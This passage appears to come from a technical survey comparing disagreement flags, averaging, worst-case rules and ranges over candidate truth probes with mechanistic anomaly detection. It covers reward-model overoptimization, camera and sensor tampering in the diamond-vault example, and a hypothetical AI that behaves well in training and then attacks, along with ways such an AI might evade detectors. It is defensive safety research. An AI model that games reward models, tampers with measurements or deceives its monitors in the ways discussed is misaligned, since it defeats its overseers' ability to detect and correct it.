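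Users may also respond to a refusal by rephrasing the question, as in Cortes and colleagues' example of a voice assistant that says it does not understand. If a disagreement flag triggered the refusal, users might keep rephrasing until the candidates happened to agree. The system would then give an answer it had good reason to withhold, so it should probably keep a record of earlier flags on the same subject.

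### Learners that ask a mentor

Some algorithms combine abstention with a mentor who supplies the right action on request. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents one that queries the mentor when plausible models disagree. The algorithm tries to imitate a human demonstrator. It keeps a list of models of the demonstrator and updates each model's weight whenever it observes the demonstrator act.

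At every step, the algorithm considers a model only if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all the likelier ones. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the algorithm asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

Suppose one model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 and another gives it 0.50. The lowest probabilities are 0.50 for "yes" and 0.05 for "no", so the algorithm outputs "yes" with probability 0.50, outputs "no" with probability 0.05 and queries with the remaining probability of 0.45. For yes/no questions, the probability of a query always equals the difference between the models' highest and lowest probabilities for "yes". The algorithm needs no threshold because it queries more often as this difference grows.

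Cohen and colleagues prove that the algorithm queries the demonstrator less and less often over time. If the true model of the demonstrator starts with weight w, the chance that it ever drops out of the qualifying set is at most α / w. As long as it stays in, any event that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in control is also unlikely with the algorithm in control, although the bound on the event's probability shrinks much more slowly than its probability under the demonstrator. These results don't require the environment to reset after mistakes, as earlier guarantees for imitation learning did.

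The algorithm still uses weights, but it is less demanding than Chow's rule because a developer needs only a lower limit on the true model's starting weight and can then choose an α well below it. The tradeoff is a weak limit on the number of requests. With two equally weighted models and α = 0.05, the formula would allow more than ten million steps with a gap of 0.45. By comparison, Li and colleagues' method needs about 120 observed outcomes to separate two candidates that differ by that much.

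Actual performance may be much better than the formula suggests. In a toy example, the algorithm imitated a travel agent recommending restaurants to three fussy clients, with about half a million possible models of the agent. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run of 32,768 steps, and no client quit. About 12,300 of the steps in each run involved a recommendation, so it asked for help on about 4% of those. The possible models included the true one by design, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is often an unrealistic assumption because no computational model will match a real demonstrator exactly.

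In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) use unfamiliarity as the main reason to ask a mentor for help. Their algorithm follows a policy chosen by weight from a known set and asks at random times to update the weights. It also asks when the current input is far from every earlier input on which the mentor took the action the algorithm is about to take. It could therefore ask about a question on which every candidate truth feature agrees.

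They measure success by the chance of getting through the whole run without a catastrophe, which is the product of the chances of avoiding one at each step. Their first result is that, in general, an algorithm that asks its mentor on a shrinking share of steps can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfect. The proof divides the possible inputs into many sections, where the right action in one gives no information about the right action in another. An algorithm that rarely asks never learns about most of the sections and has to guess in them.

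The second, positive result is that if the mentor's policy comes from a set that is learnable in the standard sense, the algorithm asks on a share of steps that goes to zero, and its shortfall in safety relative to the mentor also goes to zero. The proof also assumes that an action the mentor takes on one input would be nearly as safe on similar inputs. For truth-like features, similarity would have to mean more than similar wording, because a statement and its negation may differ by one word and need opposite answers.

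These guarantees can take a very long time to become useful. If inputs have n dimensions, the upper limit on the share of steps with a request shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(4n+2)), where T is the number of steps. Halving that limit takes about 64 times as many steps in one dimension. For a Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activation, which has 4,096 dimensions, it would take about 2^16,386 times as many. The approach would be far more practical with a representation that has only a few relevant dimensions.

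Both algorithms are designed to match the mentor rather than the truth. If the mentor is an ordinary person answering frontier questions, Cohen and colleagues' algorithm would gradually favor the human-belief feature and reduce the weight of any more accurate candidate. Experiments could serve as a competent mentor instead of a person, and an algorithm that queries rarely would then be valuable because each experiment is expensive.

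The mentor also has to be extremely reliable. One who avoids catastrophe with probability 0.999 at each step would get through 1,000 steps only about 37% of the time. Matching a mentor who is right half the time at each step is trivial, because that mentor has only about a 0.1% chance of getting through ten steps. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

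## Averages, worst cases and ranges instead of abstaining

A flag uses the candidates' probabilities only to check whether they differ. A developer could instead average them, use the lowest or report their range. Suppose three candidates give probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.70 that an action is safe, and the system may act only if the probability is at least 0.85. The system may act if the developer uses the average, which is about 0.887, but not if they use the lowest probability, 0.70. The range from 0.70 to 0.99 doesn't settle the decision because it includes values above and below 0.85.

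The flags described earlier give inconsistent results here. All three probabilities are above 0.5, so comparing yes/no answers finds no disagreement. The gap of 0.29 is just under the limit of 0.3, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence of about 0.12 bits exceeds the limit of 0.1. When a decision has a fixed requirement, it seems more sensible to flag the question whenever only some candidates meet that requirement, as is the case here.

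### Averaging

The equal-weight average is the right probability if each candidate is equally likely to be the correct one. If the 0.70 candidate instead has weight w and the other two share the rest equally, the average is

0.98 − 0.28w

This is at least 0.85 as long as w is no more than about 0.46. A developer who is sure that w is below that can act without knowing its exact value. Averaging is better than a flag in such cases because it can use rough knowledge about which candidate is right. As before, that knowledge has to come from something other than the trusted labels.

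With equal weights, the average depends on how the search happened to count the candidates. If the search returns the 0.70 feature twice, from neighboring layers, the average of the four probabilities is 0.84, and the system may no longer act. The average is also 0.84 if the 0.99 and 0.97 candidates are two versions of one feature and the developer merges them into a single candidate at 0.98. In both cases the decision can change without any new information about the action. Duplicates don't affect the lowest probability or the range.

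Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a formula for how many independent judges a group of similar ones is worth. The judges are models that score answers. If J judges are equally accurate and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, then

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Three judges with a correlation of 0.9 are equivalent to about 1.07 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, any number of judges is equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

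A developer could give less weight to candidates whose errors are highly correlated, but measuring those errors requires the true answers. The correlation between the candidates' scores is a poor substitute, because two accurate candidates will have similar scores simply by tracking the truth. A rule that penalized similarity could therefore reduce the weight of the best candidates.

Averaging can also let incorrect candidates outvote the correct one. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a committee whose members' theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. If that member is in the minority, an equal vote can approve a harmful action.

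If the 0.70 candidate in the three-candidate example is correct, the true risk is 30%, twice the permitted 15%, but the average implies a risk of 11%. The problem gets worse as the list grows. With seven or more other candidates at 0.99, the average stays above 0.85 even if the correct candidate gives a probability of zero.

Averaging works best when the candidates are noisy measurements of the same thing, such as copies of one probe fitted to resampled data. It is much less suitable when they track different things. The probe ensembles that Canavan and colleagues tested were unreliable on data designed to mislead them.

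### The worst case and maxmin expected utility

The standard theory of worst-case choice comes from economics. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) begins with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn contains 50 black and 50 red balls. Another contains 100 balls, each black or red, in an unknown proportion. A person picks an urn and a color, and wins $100 if a ball drawn from that urn is that color. People often have no preference between the colors but prefer to bet on the first urn. No single probability can explain this, because black and red in the second urn would both have to be less likely than 50%.

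Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation is that people consider a set of probabilities for the second urn and judge each bet by its lowest expected value. If someone thinks the share of black balls could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, a bet on either color has an expected payout of at least $40. The same bet on the first urn is worth $50. In general, the value of an option f is

value of f = lowest expected utility of f under any probability in the set

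and the decision-maker chooses the option with the highest such value. This is known as maxmin expected utility.

They prove that preferences follow this rule, for some set of probabilities, exactly when they satisfy a short list of conditions. One condition, about hedging, is that if someone is indifferent between two bets, choosing between them at random must be at least as good as either. With the second urn, tossing a fair coin to pick the color guarantees a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains. The theorem does not specify which probabilities belong in the set, so it does not help a developer decide which candidates to include.

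The rule also requires utilities, because the worst case depends on which outcome is bad. Suppose the three probabilities refer to the statement "this drug lowers blood pressure". For a patient whose blood pressure is too high, the cautious figure is 0.70, since the danger is that the drug won't work. For a patient whose blood pressure is already too low, the cautious figure is 0.99. A system that answers factual questions for unknown users has no basis for choosing which end of the range to report.

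Under Chow's rule, the 0.85 requirement corresponds to a loss of 100 for an unsafe action and 15 for not acting. If the loss for not acting is fixed, the worst-case rule permits the action only when every candidate meets the requirement. If a flag also means not acting, the worst-case rule and the flagging rule lead to the same actions, but operators also learn from the flag that the candidates disagree.

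The worst-case rule does better than a flag when someone has to choose and every option is risky. Suppose a doctor must give one of two antidotes immediately, and the candidates give probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.70 that the poison is arsenic. The arsenic antidote has a loss of 100 if the poison is something else, and the alternative has a loss of 40 if it is arsenic. The candidates disagree about which antidote is better, because at 0.70 the alternative has a slightly lower expected loss, 28 compared with 30. The highest expected loss across the candidates is 30 for the arsenic antidote and 39.6 for the alternative, so the worst-case rule selects the arsenic antidote, while a flag would give the doctor no guidance.

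The worst-case rule's main weakness is that a single irrelevant candidate can block every new action. For example, a feature might track whether people have already confirmed that an action is safe. It is right on every checkable question, so it remains a candidate, but it gives any new action a probability of about 0.05. The worst case for a new action is then at most about 0.05, even if a hundred other candidates give 0.99. A flag set at the 0.85 requirement would fire on all the same actions.

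### What happened with reward models

Researchers have compared averages and worst cases in ensembles of reward models. A language model trained to maximize a reward model's score eventually exploits the reward model's errors. The score then keeps rising while the true quality of the answers falls, which is called overoptimization.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five small reward models that differed only in their random seeds. A much larger "gold" reward model stood in for human judgment, both labeling the training data and measuring the true quality of the results. They compared the average score, the lowest score and a third rule that penalizes disagreement:

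score = average − λ × variance

where λ sets the size of the penalty.

In one set of tests, the system generated up to 12,500 responses to a prompt and returned the one with the highest score. The ensembles improved final quality by up to about 30% compared with a single reward model, or about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. The average, the lowest score and the variance penalty all avoided overoptimization when the labels were accurate, but only the last two did with the noisy labels.

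The results were similar when the researchers trained the language model by reinforcement learning, but the two cautious rules then needed a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

These results gave good reason for caution, but none of the rules removes the shared errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found, and later evidence is more mixed. The worst-case rule is still used. For example, *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies it to a method that trains on preferences without a separate reward model.

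Afrin and Shihab found little difference between the rules when they used five judges to pick one of 32 answers to each of 120 school math problems. Using the judges' average score led to a correct answer 10.0% of the time. Using their lowest score or a penalty for disagreement each did so 10.8% of the time, a difference well within the margin of error. The best single judge picked a correct answer 7.5% of the time. The test was weak because the model that wrote the answers got only 3% of them right. The test also involved far fewer responses than the 12,500 in Coste and colleagues' tests, which left less opportunity to exploit errors.

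The evidence for worst-case rules may not apply to truth probes. A reward model's dangerous errors are nearly always scores that are too high, because training exploits those scores, whereas a truth probe's score can be dangerous when it is either too high or too low.

### Between the average and the worst case

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the average and the worst case are the two ends of one scale. They imagine an adversary who can shift weight toward the lower scores but pays a cost for doing so. The resulting score is

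−β × ln(average of e^(−r/β))

where r is each member's score and β sets the adversary's cost. A very large β gives the average and a very small one gives the lowest score. The variance penalty is an approximation to this formula with λ = 1/(2β), and it is exact if the scores follow a normal distribution. The table applies both to the probabilities 0.99, 0.97 and 0.70.

| β | Exact formula | Average minus variance penalty |
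|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.878 | 0.878 |
| 0.1 | 0.798 | 0.799 |
| 0.01 | 0.711 | 0.012 |

In the last row, the variance penalty puts the score far below that of any candidate. Hahami and colleagues point out that no weighting of the members could justify such a result. A strong penalty can even lower the score when a candidate's score rises. If three candidates all give 0.70 and one of them rises to 1.00, the average goes up to 0.80, but with λ = 10 the penalized score drops from 0.70 to 0.60.

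The exact formula avoids both problems, but a developer would still have to choose β. In the example, the system is allowed to act only if β is above about 0.26. Hahami and colleagues suggest taking β from the penalty that reward-model training already uses to keep the language model close to its original version. Truth probes have no equivalent setting, so the choice would be almost as arbitrary as choosing a threshold for a flag.

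### Bounding harm with a cautious hypothesis

Bengio and colleagues use the worst case to put an upper limit on the risk of an action. In the committee example, one member's theory is correct, so the true probability of harm cannot be higher than the highest probability that any member's theory gives. For the three candidates, the probabilities of harm are 0.01, 0.03 and 0.30, so the limit is 0.30. Because real theories are not equally plausible, Bengio and colleagues develop two versions that account for how plausible each theory is.

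One version is for data drawn independently from a single source. It multiplies each theory's weight by its probability of harm, and uses the probability of harm from the theory with the largest product as the limit. If three candidates have weights of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 and probabilities of harm of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.30, the products are 0.006, 0.009 and 0.030. The third product is the largest, so the limit is 0.30. If the weights are instead 0.66, 0.33 and 0.01, the second candidate has the largest product and the limit is 0.03.

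With enough data, this limit is never below the true probability of harm, because the correct theory's weight approaches 1. But the proof requires that no two theories give the same probabilities for the data, which is false for surviving candidates that match on every checkable question.

The other version doesn't need this assumption and allows the data to change over time. It keeps a set of plausible theories, chosen by the same weight test as in Cohen and colleagues' imitation algorithm. A smaller α keeps more theories. The limit is the highest probability of harm that any of them gives. If the correct theory starts with a weight of 1/3, an α below 1/60 makes the limit hold at every step with a probability of at least 95%. Like unanimity, this guarantee depends on realizability, meaning that the correct theory must be on the list.

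Bengio and colleagues also discuss a case that closely resembles the diamond in the vault. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the system's sensors record harm. The two fit the data equally well as long as the sensors work. With a small enough α, both are very likely to stay in the set until the sensors first fail. If tampering with the sensors is harmful under the correct theory, the system can refuse the first action that would tamper with them. A system that averaged over the theories could approve the same action if the correct theory had little weight.

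In the experiments, an agent chose among ten actions whose rewards depended on a hidden pattern of ten bits, so it had 1,024 theories to consider. An "explosion" ended the run if a reward exceeded a set level. With a small α, the rule rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little reward. With α close to 1, the rule rejected few actions and explosions were common. Intermediate values performed about as well as averaging over the theories. The researchers list excessive caution as an open problem, because a simple theory can fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions.

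### Reporting the range

Some philosophers and statisticians argue that a single probability often overstates what the evidence supports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the main alternative, which represents a person's belief by a set of probability functions. One can think of the set as a committee, much like a list of candidate features. The range runs from the lowest to the highest probability that the functions assign to a claim.

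Peter Walley, a statistician who developed much of the theory, linked the range to betting. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the action is safe. Someone with a range of 0.70 to 0.99 would buy it at any price below 70 cents and sell it at any price above 99 cents. Between those prices, they need not do either.

Under the philosopher Isaac Levi's rule of E-admissibility, an option is admissible if it has the best expected result under at least one probability in the set. Suppose the system can also try the action on a small scale, with a fixed loss of 10 and a further loss of 20 if the action is unsafe. The table shows the expected losses.

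| Option | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.70 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 3 | 30 | 11.3 | 30 |
| Small trial | 10.2 | 10.6 | 16 | 12.3 | 16 |
| Do not act | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Averaging favors acting, and the worst-case rule favors not acting. Levi's rule allows either but excludes the trial, which isn't the best option under any of the three candidates. Maximality, a more permissive rule, excludes an option only if some other option is better under every candidate. It allows all three options here. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares these and other rules and shows with a numerical example that they can lead to different choices.

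A range gives readers more information than a flag showing only that the candidates disagree. If the candidates' probabilities of safety range from 0.70 to 0.99, a reader who requires 0.60 can act and one who requires 0.995 can decline. Only readers whose requirement lies between 0.70 and 0.99 are left undecided. A range is therefore better than a flag when many people use the same answer for different purposes. For a single user who requires 0.85, the range only explains the disagreement, and the user still has to decide what to do.

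Being undecided differs from being indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when two options are equally good, any small improvement to one would settle the choice. But here the candidates would still disagree about whether to act if the loss from not acting fell from 15 to 14, so the reader needs new evidence about the candidates or another rule for choosing.

A range also leaves out the probabilities between its endpoints. The probabilities 0.99, 0.71 and 0.70 have the same range as those in the example, but two of the three now fail the requirement. If the reader treats every probability between 0.70 and 0.99 as possible, Levi's rule also allows the trial, which is the best option when the probability of safety is between 0.75 and 0.875. Reporting each candidate's probability avoids both problems if the list is short.

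Judging ranges one at a time can also miss a good option. In a puzzle from the philosopher Adam Elga, one bet loses 10 if a coin lands heads and wins 15 if it lands tails, and a second bet does the reverse. If you know nothing about the coin's bias, each bet has an expected value anywhere from −10 to 15, so refusing either one seems defensible, but accepting both guarantees a gain of 5. Elga concluded that belief should not be imprecise because he thought no decision rule for ranges could forbid refusing both bets, though he later acknowledged that one kind of rule does. For truth-like features, a system could reduce this risk by reporting the candidates' answers to related questions together.

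New evidence can widen a range, an effect known as dilation. Suppose all three candidates assign a probability of 0.50 to a fair coin having landed heads. Someone then reveals that it landed heads if and only if the action is safe. The candidates' probabilities of heads become 0.99, 0.97 and 0.70. An operator who investigates one question can therefore increase the candidates' disagreement about it if the evidence depends on another question on which they disagree.

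A different problem with ranges of weights is that a developer who claims to know nothing about which candidate is right, and so starts with a range of 0 to 1, can never learn from test results. If a result multiplies the odds on a candidate by 9, a range of 0.2 to 0.8 for its weight narrows to about 0.69 to 0.97, but a range of 0 to 1 stays the same whatever the evidence.

Reporting ranges would be most informative for the pair of features Burns had in mind. If the human-belief feature is at 0.50 and the other is confident, the system would report either 0.50 to 0.99 or 0.01 to 0.50. A flag would be the same in both cases, but the range also shows which answer the confident candidate gives. A reader who acts on that difference is in effect choosing the confident candidate, with the same risk of choosing wrongly.

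## Comparison with mechanistic anomaly detection

Every rule so far uses only the candidates' probabilities, so none of them helps when all the candidates give the same wrong answer. Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) instead compares the process that produced an answer inside the model with the process behind earlier answers that people trust, and flags the answer if the two differ. Paul Christiano proposed the method in 2022, in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*.

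### Narrow and ambitious elicitation

Ambitious elicitation means getting a true answer from a model to any question. Narrow elicitation means detecting that something is wrong in a specific case, such as when an image of a diamond comes from a hacked camera. Narrow elicitation should be easier and is often sufficient. If an AI system proposes ten plans for protecting the diamond, its operators can discard every plan that raises an alarm and use one of the others, without learning what was wrong with the discarded plans.

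A disagreement flag is a form of narrow elicitation. If one candidate classifies "bacteria cause ulcers" as true and another as false, the flag warns operators not to rely on either, but they still don't know what causes ulcers. It is also a fairly weak form, because the candidate the developer would have followed may be right.

MAD is also narrow. *Oliver Daniels-Koch's Shortform* classifies it as an approach to eliciting latent knowledge, but a reply in the thread argues that a fully general solution would need more than MAD. The reply suggests that in practice developers might only detect tampering and then use the AI in ways for which that is enough.

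### The normal reason for an image of a diamond

Christiano returns to the diamond in the vault and the AI system that predicts what the cameras will show. Developers collect trusted cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault. They then look for the normal reason it appears, perhaps that the cameras capture light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. When the system predicts a diamond on camera in a new case, they check whether the same reason applies.

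Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The image stays the same, but not for the normal reason, because the atoms have changed. The normal reason also doesn't apply if the thief hacks the cameras, because the image then doesn't come from reflected light. Even if the replica matched the diamond atom for atom, the image would stay the same for a different reason. A diamond normally stays the same because small disturbances don't alter it, whereas here someone removed it and rebuilt it exactly. Checking whether the normal reason applies doesn't require finding a feature that represents "the diamond is there".

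In the general set-up, f is a function that takes an input and returns a number. It combines an AI model with some property of the model's output, such as the probability it gives to a diamond appearing on camera. D is the trusted set, and E[f] is the average of f over D. For a new input x*, the question is how much of the deviation

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the same reasons that make f vary within D. If the average is 0.80 and the new input gets 0.98, the deviation is 0.18. If the normal reasons account for 0.17 of that, nothing seems wrong. If they account for only 0.03, most of the deviation comes from something new.

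Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, while mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) looks for unusual processing. In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, the ARC researcher Mark Xu gives the example of a model that has learned to add. If it uses the same algorithm to add two numbers larger than any it has seen, the input is new but the mechanism is normal.

Mechanistic anomaly detection lacks a definition of "explanation". A mathematical proof of why a large network behaves as it does is probably infeasible, so ARC wants a weaker kind of argument that is still precise enough to check against a new case. Its main attempt is the "heuristic argument", which estimates a computation's behavior from its structure and can be revised when someone points out a missing consideration.

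Another example from the interview roughly illustrates how this would work. An AI checks the date every day and will attack on day 50, but its training covers only the first 40 days. A good explanation of its peaceful behavior in training has to include the step "the date check always returns 'before day 50'". That step no longer holds on day 50, so the detector raises an alarm even if nobody knows what the AI is about to do. Xu acknowledges that the same reasoning would also flag a harmless AI the first time it encountered a new year.

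### A unanimity rule for explanations

ARC's sketch of a detection rule resembles abstaining on disagreement. Suppose a diamond appears on camera in 10,000 trusted cases. In 9,700 of them nobody tried to steal it, in 299 a guard stopped a thief, and in one someone hacked the camera without the developers knowing. An analysis of the model separates these three reasons for the diamond appearing on camera but does not show which ones are good.

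The developers assume only that bad reasons account for at most a small share ε of the trusted cases, say 1%. Any group of reasons that covers at least 99% of the cases could then be the full set of good ones. Two groups qualify here, one with "nobody tried" and "guard" and the other with all three reasons. The rule accepts a new image only if every qualifying group includes the reason for it. It therefore accepts an image due to the guard and flags one due to hacking.

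This is the consistent selective strategy applied to groups of reasons instead of truth-like features, and it has a similar guarantee. If bad reasons account for at most 1% of the trusted cases, the true set of good reasons is one of the qualifying groups, so every image the rule accepts has a good reason.

It also has similar problems. If the guard had stopped a thief in only 50 of the 10,000 cases, "nobody tried" would cover more than 99% of them by itself, and the rule would flag the guard's successes. Lowering ε to 0.1% would fix this, but the developers would then have to be more certain that the trusted set was clean. ARC also warns that the analysis must not be able to divide reasons arbitrarily. If every case could have its own reason, then for any given reason, some qualifying group would leave it out, and the rule would flag everything. A search that keeps every linear probe consistent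 with the labels fails for much the same reason.

### What each method needs and what it misses

Disagreement flags need a short list of truth-like features that includes the correct one, and enough labels to rule out most of the others. Mechanistic anomaly detection instead needs a trusted set of cases where outcomes were good for the right reasons, and a way to compare internal processes. Ensuring that the trusted set meets this condition may be as hard as ensuring that the list includes the correct feature, because the detector would treat any common but unnoticed tampering as normal.

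The two methods can agree or differ in four ways. The table gives an example of each, assuming that both methods work as intended.

| Candidates | Mechanism | Example | Disagreement flag | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Normal | A model trained on medical text from 1970 attributes ulcers to stress and acid | No flag | No flag |
| Disagree | Normal | A model works out the bacterial cause by its usual reasoning, while the human-belief feature follows the doctors | Flag | No flag |
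| Agree | Anomalous | A thief hacks the camera, and every candidate follows the image | No flag | Flag |
| Disagree | Anomalous | A thief hacks the camera, and one candidate tracks the diamond itself | Flag | Flag |

When the candidates agree and the mechanism is normal, the answer is usually right, as with "Paris is in France". In the ulcer example the answer is wrong, but neither method would detect the error because the candidates agree and the model applies the false theory in its usual way.

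In the second row, MAD lets through a correct answer that a disagreement flag would withhold. This could be a large advantage on frontier questions, where disagreement may be common. But the normal mechanism might also produce a wrong answer to such a question, and MAD would let that through too.

MAD adds the most protection in the third row, where all the candidates share an error. But a new mechanism can also be harmless when the candidates agree. In one of ARC's examples, a model answers "yes" when asked whether at least one of two statements is true. If the first statement was the true one in every trusted case, and now only the second is, the mechanism is new, but the candidates agree and the answer is correct. A detector could flag the answer needlessly.

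Which anomalies MAD can detect also depends on how far back the explanation goes. A human-belief feature computes what a viewer would conclude from the video in the same way whether or not the camera works, so an explanation that started from the video would look normal after a hack. To detect the hack, the explanation also has to include why the model expects the video to show a diamond.

### Experiments on quirky models

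No one can yet test MAD in its full form because it lacks a definition of explanation. Experiments use statistical substitutes, such as how far a model's activations are from those in trusted cases. In December 2023, the research group EleutherAI published a test with "quirky" models that had learned to answer accurately when "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to follow an unreliable rule when "Bob" did. Bob's rule sometimes gave the right answer, but for the wrong reason. A detector that had seen only Alice's easy questions achieved an average AUROC of 0.95 at recognizing when models used Bob's rule on hard ones.

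A detector could pass that test just by noticing the name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made the test harder by using 16 names for each mode. The trusted set contained the easiest quarter of questions, with four of the Alice-like names. The test set contained the hardest quarter, with the other 12 names of each kind. They trained versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on arithmetic, facts about cities, science questions and several other tasks.

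One of their detectors was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation lies from the trusted average and counts a deviation as larger in directions where trusted activations vary little. Another, the local outlier factor, compares the density of activations around a given activation with the density around its neighbors. Other detectors used estimates of how much each part of the network affected the answer.

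The local outlier factor, trained only on trusted data, had an average AUROC of 0.846 for Mistral and 0.762 for Llama. A different detector, which could also use the test examples without anomaly labels, averaged 0.936 and 0.791. AUROC varied widely between tasks. The table shows the best AUROC for some of them, taken from the paper's summary of results.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
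| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Populations of cities | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.957 | 0.558 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.952 | 0.583 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.760 | 0.741 |
| Science questions | 0.642 | 0.572 |

These figures somewhat overstate how well a developer could do, because a developer would not know in advance which detector would work best. Detection was nearly perfect on arithmetic and close to chance on several other tasks. On the hemisphere and science questions, there was little to detect because Llama never properly learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name. The science questions were also flawed, because over 99% of the easy ones had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false". But the detectors also did poorly on populations and sentiment, where Llama did learn Bob's rule.

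Even the detectors with the better average AUROCs would be hard to rely on in practice. If the scores of normal and anomalous examples followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.85 would catch about 28% of anomalies at a false-alarm rate of 2%. With an AUROC of 0.94, it would catch a little over half.

The detectors worked about equally well whether or not Alice and Bob would have given the same answer. The best detector for Mistral had an AUROC of 0.926 on questions where their answers matched and 0.964 where they differed. A disagreement flag, which compares the two answers, could not have flagged any of the matching cases. Bob's answers were correct in those cases, so flagging them would have prevented no errors, but it would have warned operators that the model was using an unreliable method.

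Johnston and colleagues also trained something close to a truth probe to separate common misconceptions from correct statements, and used its score to recognize Bob's mode. For Mistral, its AUROC was 0.912 on populations but only 0.408 on addition, where other detectors were nearly perfect. It seems that a detector can identify a change in how a model computes a sum even when a probe for falsehood gives no useful signal.

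It is unclear how far these results apply to stronger models. Mistral, the less capable of the two models, was easier to monitor, but Johnston and colleagues point out that two models are too few to establish a trend. By contrast, earlier work found that harmful or unusual requests were easier to detect in larger models. The triggers were also simple names that the researchers had chosen, and a real failure would probably not have triggers like these.

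### The measurement-tampering benchmark

An earlier benchmark, *Benchmarks for detecting measurement tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), is closer to the vault. It used generated stories with questions about what had happened, each with a true answer and a measurement that could be wrong. In the trusted set, the measurement was known to match the truth. The aim was to train a classifier on that set to recognize false measurements elsewhere, again judged by AUROC.

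Daniels-Koch describes the general problem as one where several measurements together are good enough to supervise a model as long as nobody tampers with them. Successful tampering makes all the measurements agree on something false, so comparing them doesn't reveal the tampering.

Comparing truth-like features might still work, because a feature that predicts the measurement and one that tracks the truth would differ when the measurement was false. The benchmark could therefore test disagreement flags fairly directly, as long as a search found both features.

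### Objections to ARC's programme

In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi (2025) describes in detail what could go wrong. He worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and had become very skeptical of its plans by the time he left, although he thinks the research could still produce useful techniques. Several people at ARC have replied to him.

Mechanistic anomaly detection can raise false alarms in new situations. Suppose a robber arrives with an unfamiliar drill and the AI stops him with an unfamiliar defense. The diamond is safe, but for a reason that doesn't appear in the trusted set. A detector strict enough to catch every new form of tampering might flag this too. For familiar situations, Xu proposes collecting more data. After a million clean cases from one source, a new case from that source should show a never-seen mechanism only about one time in a million. This estimate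 doesn't apply to frontier questions, which by definition come from a different source.

ARC recognized this problem from the beginning and suggested adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. A successful defense affects both the camera and the plate by keeping the diamond in place. A thief hiding a theft has to falsify each sensor's reading separately. A detector could therefore accept new reasons for the readings as long as they affect both sensors through the usual shared cause.

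A related idea relies on tampering being fragile. If someone removes half the steps from a plan to fake both sensors, one sensor may show a diamond and the other an empty vault. Removing half the steps from an honest defense should make both sensors show an empty vault. This test fails if the robber is also attacking the sensors. With half of the AI's defense missing, the robber would succeed in hacking one sensor but not the other, and the conflict would make it look as if an honest AI had tampered with them.

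None of these ideas is a working method, and an ARC researcher who replied to Matolcsi named false alarms as one of the three objections that concerned him most. False alarms tend to make MAD withhold new solutions. Disagreement flags have a milder version of this problem. An unfamiliar defense would not trigger a flag by itself, because every candidate might correctly indicate that the diamond was safe. But new knowledge often would, so disagreement flags tend to withhold new conclusions.

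Suppose an AI behaves well in training only because this helps it gain power later. When it attacks, it is arguably still acting to gain power, so the mechanism may look normal. Christiano hopes that a finer explanation would distinguish the attack from training. In training, the AI's answers vary because its beliefs vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed, whereas during an attack they vary because its strategy does. It isn't obvious that a detector could make this distinction without also flagging many harmless changes.

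Disagreement flags avoid this objection because they don't depend on anything having changed since training. If one candidate tracks what the AI believes and another tracks what it would say to deceive people, they should differ whenever it deceives, however long it has planned to. But it is difficult to find both features and keep both on the list of candidates.

A language model learns that "Obama" often follows "Barack", and the network contains no deeper reason for this. If an explanation is allowed to assume this fact without explaining it, it might also assume that the model behaves well whenever people ask it to. The explanation would then omit the reason for the good behavior, which a detector needs to check.

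ARC took a more confident position in a reply it posted in 2026. It now aims to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system and to accept brute facts only about data from the outside world. It also prefers simple facts to complicated ones. A model can record that "Obama" follows "Barack" in a tiny part of its parameters, whereas "the model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. The reply is a reasonable answer to the objection in principle, but it makes finding explanations a larger task. For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for an explanation of roughly the same size.

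Disagreement flags compare scores and don't explain anything, so this objection doesn't apply to them. The closest equivalent is that a search may return a short list of features without any proof that the list is complete.

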